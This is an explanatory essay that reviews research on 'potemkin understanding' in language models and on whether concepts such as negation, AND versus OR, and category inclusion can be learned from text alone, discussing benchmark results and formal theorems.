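In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argue that some model errors can't be the kind of lapse a person would make. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when it completed a poem in that scheme, it offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't. Mancoridis and colleagues think no person would give this combination of answers, and they call it potemkin understanding, after the sham villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

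Their theory begins with why exams work for people. An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions, but that is enough because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time.

In the formal version, an interpretation f gives each relevant string, such as a definition or an example, the value 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

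if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f\* on the whole keystone but not everywhere else. Here is an invented example, with three interpretations of "The soup is not hot":

| Interpretation | Steaming soup | Lukewarm soup | Chilled soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | false | true | true |
| "The soup is cold" | false | false | true |
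| "The soup is lukewarm" | false | true | false |

If people only had the first two interpretations, the question about lukewarm soup would be a keystone by itself. But a model with the third interpretation would pass it and then answer incorrectly about chilled soup. A keystone is in effect a contrast test that rules out every neighbouring concept people confuse with the one being tested, and it can miss neighbouring concepts that only a model would use.

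To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had the models classify items as examples or non-examples of a concept, generate an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The table covers only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

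| Model | Classifying, published rate | Classifying, share wrong | Generating, share wrong | Editing, share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
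| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |

The published rates for classifying are twice the share of wrong answers, so guessing, which would get half of these questions wrong, scores 1. This scale is reasonable, and Llama's rate of 0.57 means that it got more than 70% of the questions right, but a reader who takes it to mean 57% wrong will think Llama did worse than guessing. The rates for generating and editing are not doubled.

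### Whether these errors are potemkins

The argument depends on whether giving a correct definition shows that a person understands the concept. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, and Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their questions to people for comparison. Instead, they present selected errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make.

They also tried a stricter keystone, the definition plus up to four correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications, which they describe as modest. But ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. If all questions were equally hard and independent, 0.19 would correspond to about 85% accuracy per question and 0.40 to about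 91%.

Some of the tasks also require more than having the concept. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. To apply this concept, a model might have to fill a three-by-three table of payoffs so that exactly four outcomes were optimal, sometimes without repeating a number, a task that many economists would need several attempts to complete. Gemini 2.0 failed all its generation tasks in game theory but only 18% of those on psychological biases. Tasks on rhymes and syllables are difficult for a different reason, because a language model receives words as tokens, without their sounds.

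The psychological biases were hard to classify for a different reason. The examples came from Reddit posts, and the correct answer was the one that at least two of three psychologists chose, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with the third. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, got 41% of these examples wrong but only 9% of those from game theory, where the answers are exact.

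The formal theory cannot distinguish a lapse from a lack of understanding, because it identifies what a system understands with the answers it gives. A tired poet who misjudges a single haiku therefore has an interpretation other than f\*. To say that the poet still understands haikus, we would have to separate competence from performance, and then we would also have to ask whether the models' errors are failures of competence or only of performance.

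Another test by Mancoridis and colleagues helps separate the three readings. They asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then had each model classify its own in a new conversation. A model with a stable but different concept should be consistent across the two tasks. With the doubling undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 about 31%, which is hard to reconcile with any stable concept. Qwen2-VL contradicted itself only about 6% of the time, although it misclassified a third of the researchers' examples. That result fits a stable but different concept better, unless the model's own examples were easier to classify. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 contradicted themselves no more than 2% of the time.

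In an automated version, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded their own answers. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own errors. That holds only if every mismatch comes from misunderstanding, but an arithmetic slip would also be counted as a mismatch.

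### Newer models

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the same design to five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It replaced the 32 concepts with 400 puzzles in which a solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The models also had to write the rule as a program, judge other pairs, make a new pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a result.

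The models solved 63–89% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five further tests on only 21–58%. Part of that gap comes from requiring a model to pass every test, because a model that independently passed each one 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. At least one team member other than the puzzle's author had found the right grid for each new puzzle, but no group of people took the five tests.

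Beger and colleagues included a control that the original study lacked by retesting GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different tests, and in 20.2% when given the same kind of test five times. Without the test of making new pairs, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. So most of its failures on puzzles it could do were of a kind that repeating one type of test would also have revealed, and they look more like lapses than like a gap between stating a rule and using it.

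The programs are evidence against the idea that a model consistently uses a different rule. When a model wrote a program that solved the original puzzle but then failed another test, its wrong answer matched the program's output only 21% of the time. This figure is bound to be low, because a perfect program would disagree with every wrong answer, but it still means that few of these errors came from following a slightly wrong program. Most of the models had little time to reason, so the study doesn't show how many of the contradictions more time would remove.

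### Giving people and models the same test

People may make some of these errors too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated picture of what people can do. Testing people as well corrects for this only if the tests make similar demands on people and models.

Firestone describes three ways to achieve this, with examples from image recognition:

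- **Limit the machine as people are limited.** Changes to a picture that people can't see may cause a network to mistake one object for another. When researchers made networks view pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to turn a cat into a dog also made people see a dog, at least at a glance.
- **Limit people as the machine is limited.** Some networks label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have no way to answer "a meaningless pattern". People who had to pick from the networks' labels tended to agree with them.
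- **Fit the material to each.** People's recognition of an object collapses when the visible patch shrinks below a certain size, while networks' recognition seemed to fade gradually. The researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit networks, the networks' recognition collapsed too.

Comparisons between people and language models can depend on how each is prepared for the test. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching subjects with verbs across nested clauses. Millière and Rathkopf report that Andrew Lampinen noticed a difference in preparation: the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. The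 models may have learned something from the examples, as the people may have from their training.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the same imbalance in tests that give people practice trials and attention checks. Yoon and colleagues' questions still lack human scores. A fair comparison on them would tell both people and models that some questions contain *not* and that they should take the word literally, then give both the same practice questions. It would also either let the models reason before answering or make people answer immediately, in a word or two.

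### Evidence for each reading

To show that a model lacks a concept, a tester must find that the model still fails after plausible obstacles are removed, and that it succeeds on tasks that differ only in not requiring the concept. Firestone gives the example of nine image-recognition networks that learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Their success on touching and enclosing makes it unlikely that the pictures or the method of answering caused the failure. Comparable evidence for negation would be a model that can answer questions containing *usually* but still guesses on equally odd questions containing *not*, even after instructions, examples and plenty of time.

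To show that a competing process overrides the concept, researchers need to identify that process on one set of subjects, then correct errors on another set by weakening it. Random interventions of the same size should not correct these errors. With the process weakened, the model should also answer contrast tests correctly, since a model that no longer answers "Madrid" might only be switching to a stock alternative.

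The claim that a model has a different concept has to predict its correct answers as well as its errors. Suppose a model judges whether "The soup is not hot" is true of ten steaming soups, ten lukewarm ones and ten chilled ones, and gets 20 of the 30 right. If it takes "not hot" to mean "cold", all ten errors will be about lukewarm soup, and giving it more time will not remove them. If it has the correct concept but a competing association overrides it, errors should be more common where that association is stronger, and most should disappear once the tester weakens it.

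## Whether text alone can supply these concepts

Extra time to reason can help a model only if it learned the relevant concepts in training. A base model is trained on text, and Bender and Koller hold that text can't supply meanings because it contains words but not the world they describe. Researchers can now examine that claim for particular concepts, using theorems and training experiments published since then.

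### What truthful text gives away

People mostly write what they believe, so the sentences that occur together in a text can usually be true together. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, worked out what a learner could get from this. They began with an unrealistically simple writer, who picks each sentence at random from all those that are true in the writer's situation. For such writers, they proved that

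x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx)

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y.

Suppose that a third of writers have steaming soup, a third have lukewarm soup and a third have chilled soup. Their language has only three sentences: "It is hot", "It is not hot" and "It is cold". A writer with steaming soup can only write that it is hot, and a writer with lukewarm soup can only write that it is not hot. A writer with chilled soup picks "not hot" or "cold" at random each time. Two-sentence texts then occur at these rates:

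| First sentence | … then "It is hot" | … then "It is not hot" | … then "It is cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hot | 4/12 | 0 | 0 |
| It is not hot | 0 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| It is cold | 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

In the bottom row, "It is not hot" follows "It is cold" exactly as often as "It is cold" follows itself, so "cold" entails "not hot". The two figures in the middle row differ, so "not hot" doesn't entail "cold". A zero means that the two sentences can't both be true.

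A learner who has never touched soup could therefore use these frequencies to tell the negation of "hot" from its opposite, "cold", since only "not hot" follows from every sentence incompatible with "hot".

The same method separates AND from OR, because "p and q" entails p, but "p or q" doesn't. It works only because the writers tell the truth. If they all picked false sentences at random, the calculation would reverse every entailment, and the learner would mistake AND for OR.

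### Writers who avoid repeating themselves

Real writers don't pick truths at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore described a more realistic writer, who weighs how much a sentence tells the reader against the cost of producing it, such as its length. This writer gains nothing by telling readers what they already know. The test for entailment becomes

x entails y exactly when p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

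where $ marks the end of the text. The ratio on the left compares adding y after x with stopping after x, and the ratio on the right compares repeating y with stopping after y. A repeated sentence tells the reader nothing, so the right-hand ratio depends only on costs. If x entails y, then y also tells the reader nothing new after x, and the two ratios are equal. Writing c for cost, both come to exp(c($) − c(y)).

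In an example with invented figures, writers who have written "Rex is a dog" repeat it once for every 1,000 times they stop there. After "Rex is a poodle", they add "Rex is a dog" at the same rate, so being a poodle entails being a dog. In the other direction, writers who have written "Rex is a dog" add "Rex is a poodle" once for every 50 times they stop, because it is news, but they repeat "Rex is a poodle" only once for every 1,000. These ratios differ, so being a dog doesn't entail being a poodle. A learner could use this test to tell which category includes the other, which similarity would not reveal.

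How well the formula fits ordinary text depends on how often people write what they have already implied. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that speakers repeat information in case the listener misunderstood. People also spell out consequences when they argue or explain, and a mathematical proof consists largely of sentences that follow from earlier ones. Where such writing is common, an entailed sentence could be more likely to come next than an unrelated one, although the theory assumes it is less likely. Text would still contain evidence of entailment, but the learner would have to treat a higher probability as the sign of it, rather than a lower one.

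The theory also requires a lot of text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that a learner that only counted sentences would need about 10^10 of them to test entailment between four-word sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 trained on. For ten-word sentences it would need about 10^17, an increase of about 15 times for each extra word. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, which should help. But the formula uses the probability that someone writes y twice in a row, and people do this so rarely that training does little to make a model's estimate accurate.

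Merrill and colleagues tried the method on a miniature language with seven utterances about three possible situations. They generated the text with a program that behaved like their ideal writer. Even a simple model that predicted each utterance from the previous two could partly separate entailed pairs from the others by the probabilities it assigned. It needed less text to do this than counting did.

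They also proved, more generally, that if every difference in meaning changes the probability of at least one text, a perfect predictor's probabilities contain enough information to recover any relation between meanings. The proof doesn't provide a method for recovering the relation, and a real network might never find one.

### Whether networks find the difference between AND and OR

Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021), in *AND does not mean OR*, trained small networks on an invented logical language. It had five interchangeable symbols for AND, five for OR and five for NOT. If a network had learned what the symbols do, the lists of numbers it held for the five ANDs should have resembled one another more than they resembled those for the ORs. Traylor and colleagues used four kinds of training text:

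- any grammatical sentences,
- only sentences that could be true,
- the shortest sentences that were true in two chosen situations and false in two others,
- sentences that could be true, each followed by a list stating which of its parts were true.

Nearly all the networks separated NOT from AND and OR, but only one, a small transformer trained on the text with truth values, completely separated AND from OR.

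The success with NOT is weak evidence that the network grasps negation. NOT applies to one statement while the other symbols join two, so a network could tell them apart by grammar. The language had no other symbol that applied to a single statement, such as "it is the case that", so the experiment didn't test whether the network could distinguish NOT from a symbol with the same grammar.

AND and OR have the same grammar, so a network needs some other clue to tell them apart. The second kind of text provides one by leaving out sentences that can't be true, so "p and not p" never appears, while "p or not p" is allowed. But such impossible sentences are rare. When networks trained on the unfiltered text wrote grammatical sentences, at least 97% of them could be true, which suggests that removing impossible sentences from the training text would have changed it very little.

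These networks had at most 545,000 adjustable connections, compared with billions in current language models. Traylor and colleagues also examined only the numbers a network starts with for each symbol, so they could have missed a difference between AND and OR that appeared in later layers. They regarded their negative result as suggestive, and experiments with larger networks have since given a more positive result.

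### Text that states what is equal

Some texts state outright that two expressions have the same value. Programmers write such assertions into their code, and "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" does something similar in English. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much these assertions could teach. They imagined a learner that could ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always get a correct answer.

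They proved that this is enough if each expression keeps the same value wherever it occurs, a property they call strong transparency. For each expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value. In arithmetic, "2 + 2" and "1 + 3" would both lead to "4". Two expressions have the same value exactly when they lead to the same string.

They also proved that assertions can be insufficient when values depend on context. For example, a family of languages might differ only in a secret number M, which may be infinite, and include the sentence "n is less than M" for every whole number n. If a learner has checked values of n up to 5,000 and found the sentence true every time, M could still be 5,001 or infinite. The sentence for n = 5,001 is false in the first case and true in the second. The learner can make more checks, but after any finite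 number it will face the same problem with a larger M.

The theorem is about finite evidence, so it would apply equally to a learner that wasn't confined to text. Someone who ran a program containing the secret number would see the same answers for the same values of n, and would be stuck at the same point. The theorem also has little bearing on the truth table for *not*. A table for one statement has two rows, so only four tables are possible, and two checks are enough to identify the right one.

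Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 checks for numbers up to a million. They state that they have not proved anything about natural languages.

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether ordinary training can achieve what the first theorem allows. They trained networks about the size of the smallest GPT-2 on equations such as "(T and F) = (F or F)", in which both sides are expressions built from T, F, *and*, *or* and *not*. No equation had a plain T or F on either side, so the text never directly stated an expression's value. The networks then had to work out the values of new expressions.

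In a second version of the language, writing "not T" also changed the meaning of T in certain other parts of the same sentence, so values depended on context.

| Kind of network | Accuracy with fixed values | Accuracy with values that depend on context |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next symbol | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Fills in hidden symbols | 95.4% | 50.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. The 91.1% is an average over five ways of posing the question, and the results varied widely between them.

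A network must treat *and* and *or* differently to evaluate these expressions, so Wu and colleagues showed that text prediction can teach the difference when the text is suitable. But their equations don't determine which of the two words means AND, just as the pattern of red and blue sentences didn't. Every equation would still hold if we swapped the meanings of T and F and also swapped those of *and* and *or*.

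The networks also needed the equations to be arranged helpfully. For every equation a = b, the text also contained b = a, a = a and b = b. Wu and colleagues tested what happened without these additions, using a probe that judged from a next-symbol network's internal states whether two expressions were equal:

| Training text contained | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| a = b only | 50.5% |
| a = b and b = a | 50.3% |
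| a = b, a = a and b = b | 92.7% |
| All four | 98.8% |

People seldom write sentences like "corgis are corgis", so ordinary prose may not teach the meaning of "is" through them. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a small proportion of such sentences would be enough to teach it.

English also isn't strongly transparent, because replacing a phrase with another that refers to the same thing can change whether a sentence is true. Wu and colleagues tested the largest GPT-2 and BERT models on sentences like "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". Replacing "Yuri Gagarin" with "the first person in space" can make this sentence false, since she may not know that he was, but replacing "Lao" with "the official language of Laos" can't. Probes distinguished the two kinds of replacement no better than guessing.

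Both models are far smaller than current ones, and the test concerns beliefs and desires, not negation. The proof that assertions are sufficient doesn't cover English, because English isn't strongly transparent. But strong transparency isn't required for learning, so text might still be enough.

### Whether hidden intentions set a limit

People rely on the situation to complete what they mean. A Mandarin speaker can ask "Have chewing gum?" and leave out the word for *you*, because the listener knows who is being asked. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, calculate how much of a speaker's intended meaning anyone could recover from the words alone. They start from this equation:

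H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

M is the meaning the speaker intends, U is the utterance and C is the context. H(M | U) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the words are known, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who also knows the context, and I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the context removes. Cheng and Cotterell assume that H(M | U, C) is small because conversations usually succeed. On this assumption, I(M; C | U) makes up most of H(M | U), and a reader who has only the words can't resolve that part of the uncertainty.

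This uncertainty puts a ceiling on how often any method can recover the meaning. With k possible meanings, the probability p of choosing the right one satisfies

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(k − 1)

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the choice is right.

Suppose there are four possible meanings and the words leave one bit of uncertainty. Then no method can recover the meaning more than about 81% of the time, however much text it has learned from. At p = 0.81, H₂(p) is about 0.70 and log₂ 3 is about 1.585, so the right-hand side of the inequality is 1 − 0.30/1.585, or about 0.81, and a larger p would break the inequality. Reaching 81% requires the words to make one meaning 81% likely and divide the rest evenly among the other three. If the words instead leave two meanings equally likely, the uncertainty is still one bit, but the best possible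 score is 50%. In either case, a listener whose context settles the meaning would be right every time.

Cheng and Cotterell studied about 905,000 short lines of Mandarin television subtitles, a fifth of which omitted the pronoun. They calculated that nobody could identify the intended pronoun from a line alone more than about 93% or 94% of the time. A simple rule, which copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85% of the time. Classifiers that used the internal states of six language models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, did not do much better than this rule.

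Being unable to recover a writer's intentions does not prevent a learner from acquiring the concept NOT. Someone who finds "She didn't go" on a scrap of paper can't tell who she is or where she didn't go, and reading more books won't help. But they still know that the sentence contradicts "She went", said of the same person and trip. Learning *not* requires a pattern that recurs across many occasions, so it doesn't depend on the facts about a single occasion that are needed to recover the writer's intention.

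A Mandarin speaker who saw only the subtitles could not exceed this ceiling either, so failing to recover an intention doesn't show that a reader lacks a concept. Language models also usually read more than one line at a time. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, so a model reading a whole dialogue has some of the information that their calculation leaves out.

The limit could still make it harder to learn how English speakers use *not*. If someone writes "All the boys didn't leave" and nothing else in the text shows how many left, a learner can't tell which of the sentence's two readings the writer meant, so the example provides little evidence about the usual scope of *not* with *all*. A learner could have the concept of negation and still be unsure about this usage.

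### Traces of categories in text

To learn inclusion from text, a model has to learn which categories include which. Some phrases make this nearly explicit, as "birds such as robins" does by marking *bird* as the wider word. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious clue from earlier research, the distributional inclusion hypothesis. It holds that a wider word (a hypernym) can appear in every context where its narrower words (hyponyms) appear, and in others too. For example, *animal* can replace *dog* in sentences like "The dog is asleep", but it can also be used in sentences about cats. Because this relation is asymmetric, a learner could use it to infer which of two related words is wider.

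The hypothesis needs some qualification. In a sentence like "No dogs barked", "dogs" can safely be replaced by a narrower word such as "poodles", but not by a broader one such as "animals", so a learner would have to take account of negation before relying on the clue. People also choose words for reasons other than truth. They write "I walked the dog" much more often than "I walked the animal", although the second is true whenever the first is.

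Text can also group things without naming the groups. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, invented eight things and arranged them in a tree. The two things in each pair shared the most properties, and things in opposite halves of the tree shared the fewest. The researchers wrote sentences stating that a thing had a property, such as "bisder chubbles bragely", and mixed them into the ordinary training text of two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. The invented sentences made up about 2–4% of the tokens, and the models still learned only by predicting text.

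The text said that bisder had a certain property but never said whether ruper, the other member of the pair, had it. The models still assigned a higher probability to ruper having that property than to ruper having properties that the text gave only to more distant things. This preference disappeared when the researchers left out the properties the pair shared, so the models must have used them to group the things. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, an algorithm that grouped similar internal states recovered the whole tree.

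This is property induction, and similarity is enough to explain it. If two things share many properties, a network may represent them similarly, and what it learns about one will affect its predictions about the other. Because the training text had no words for the categories and never stated that one included another, the experiment couldn't test whether the models would extend a property from a category to its members but not from the members to the category.

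Larger models extended properties to the other member of a pair less strongly than smaller ones trained on the same invented sentences. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise individual facts faster and so have less need to group things. In the Pythia family, larger models did memorise the facts faster. But the weaker extension might also be justified. Over 5,000 training steps, the text repeatedly stated the properties that bisder and ruper shared but never gave ruper the extra one, which a learner could reasonably take as evidence that ruper didn't have it.

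Models that had already read more ordinary text generalised more strongly. The models gradually lost the grouping when training continued without the invented sentences. They also lost it when new text sorted the same things into different categories, and they learned the new categories less well than models that had never learned the old ones. Real categories such as birds should be more secure, because they keep appearing in ordinary text.

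### From words to pictures

A model might learn from text that crows are birds without being able to apply this to anything outside text. Xu and colleagues tested this by connecting a language model to an image network that had never received any text. They trained only the link between the two, using questions such as "Is there a crow in this image?" The pictures covered 1,216 narrow categories, which belonged to 53 wider ones. In the strictest version, they never identified any training picture as an example of a wider category.

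The combined system could still recognise wider categories in new pictures more often than chance, for instance by identifying a crow as a bird. It did little better than chance when the researchers replaced the trained language model with one that had random connection strengths. The information that *bird* covers crows, parrots and cardinals had therefore come from text. In Harnad's scheme, a word can inherit its grounding from other words, and *bird* seems to have become connected to pictures in this way, through words like *crow*.

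The transfer had a limit, however. Xu and colleagues scrambled the labels on the training pictures so that, for example, kayaks were labeled *crow* and hummus was labeled *cardinal*. A system that followed the rule "if it is a crow, it is a bird" would have classified the kayak pictures as birds, but this one performed at chance. When the researchers shuffled labels only within a category, labeling penguins *crow* and eagles *cardinal*, the system did about as well as with the correct labels.

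The pictures in a category apparently had to look alike, but they didn't have to show that category's real members. Across the 53 wider categories, the system did better on those whose pictures were more similar, while the language model's knowledge of a category from text made no detectable difference. In a smaller test, the researchers swapped the pictures of whole categories, birds with school supplies and desserts with furniture. On a scale from 0 to 100, the system scored 51.5 with the swapped pictures and 57.5 with the correct ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The baseline was 34.7.

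Someone with the concept of inclusion could follow the rule even with kayaks. A person told that kayaks count as crows in a certain game, and that crows count as birds as usual, would conclude that kayaks count as birds. But the failure doesn't show that the language model lacks the rule. The link between the two networks learned only to produce correct answers to questions about the narrow categories. With scrambled pictures, it may have done so without putting the language model into the state that the word *crow* normally produces. If so, the rule would have had nothing to apply to.

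### Learning from more than text

For comparison, Portelance, Frank and Jurafsky (2024), in *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language*, studied networks that learned to answer questions about pictures of simple blocks. Without definitions or built-in logic, the networks learned to interpret *and* and *or*, as well as graded meanings for *behind*, *in front of*, *more* and *fewer*. How hard a word was to learn depended on how often it occurred in the training questions. The study did not include *not*.

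Pictures with correct answers provide a clue for telling AND from OR that the equations between T and F lacked. If a picture shows three red balls, two red cubes and one blue cube, the answer to "How many things are red and cubes?" is two, while six things are red or cubes. A network that confused the two words would give the wrong number, and training would correct it. A text that accurately described the objects and stated both numbers would contain the same clue, so the experiment doesn't show that a learner needs vision to learn AND and OR.

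Cheng and Cotterell point out that the most capable language models no longer train on text alone, so their success with *not* or with proofs doesn't by itself show what a model can learn from text. These models also train on images, people's judgements of their answers, and problems whose answers a program can check. A program that accepts valid arguments and rejects invalid ones gives a model direct evidence about which steps preserve truth, whereas a reader of ordinary text has to infer this from what people choose to write.

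Base models are better evidence of whether text alone can supply these concepts. Bürger et al. and Zhou et al. found that these models take account of *not*, but the models often still favour the wrong answer.
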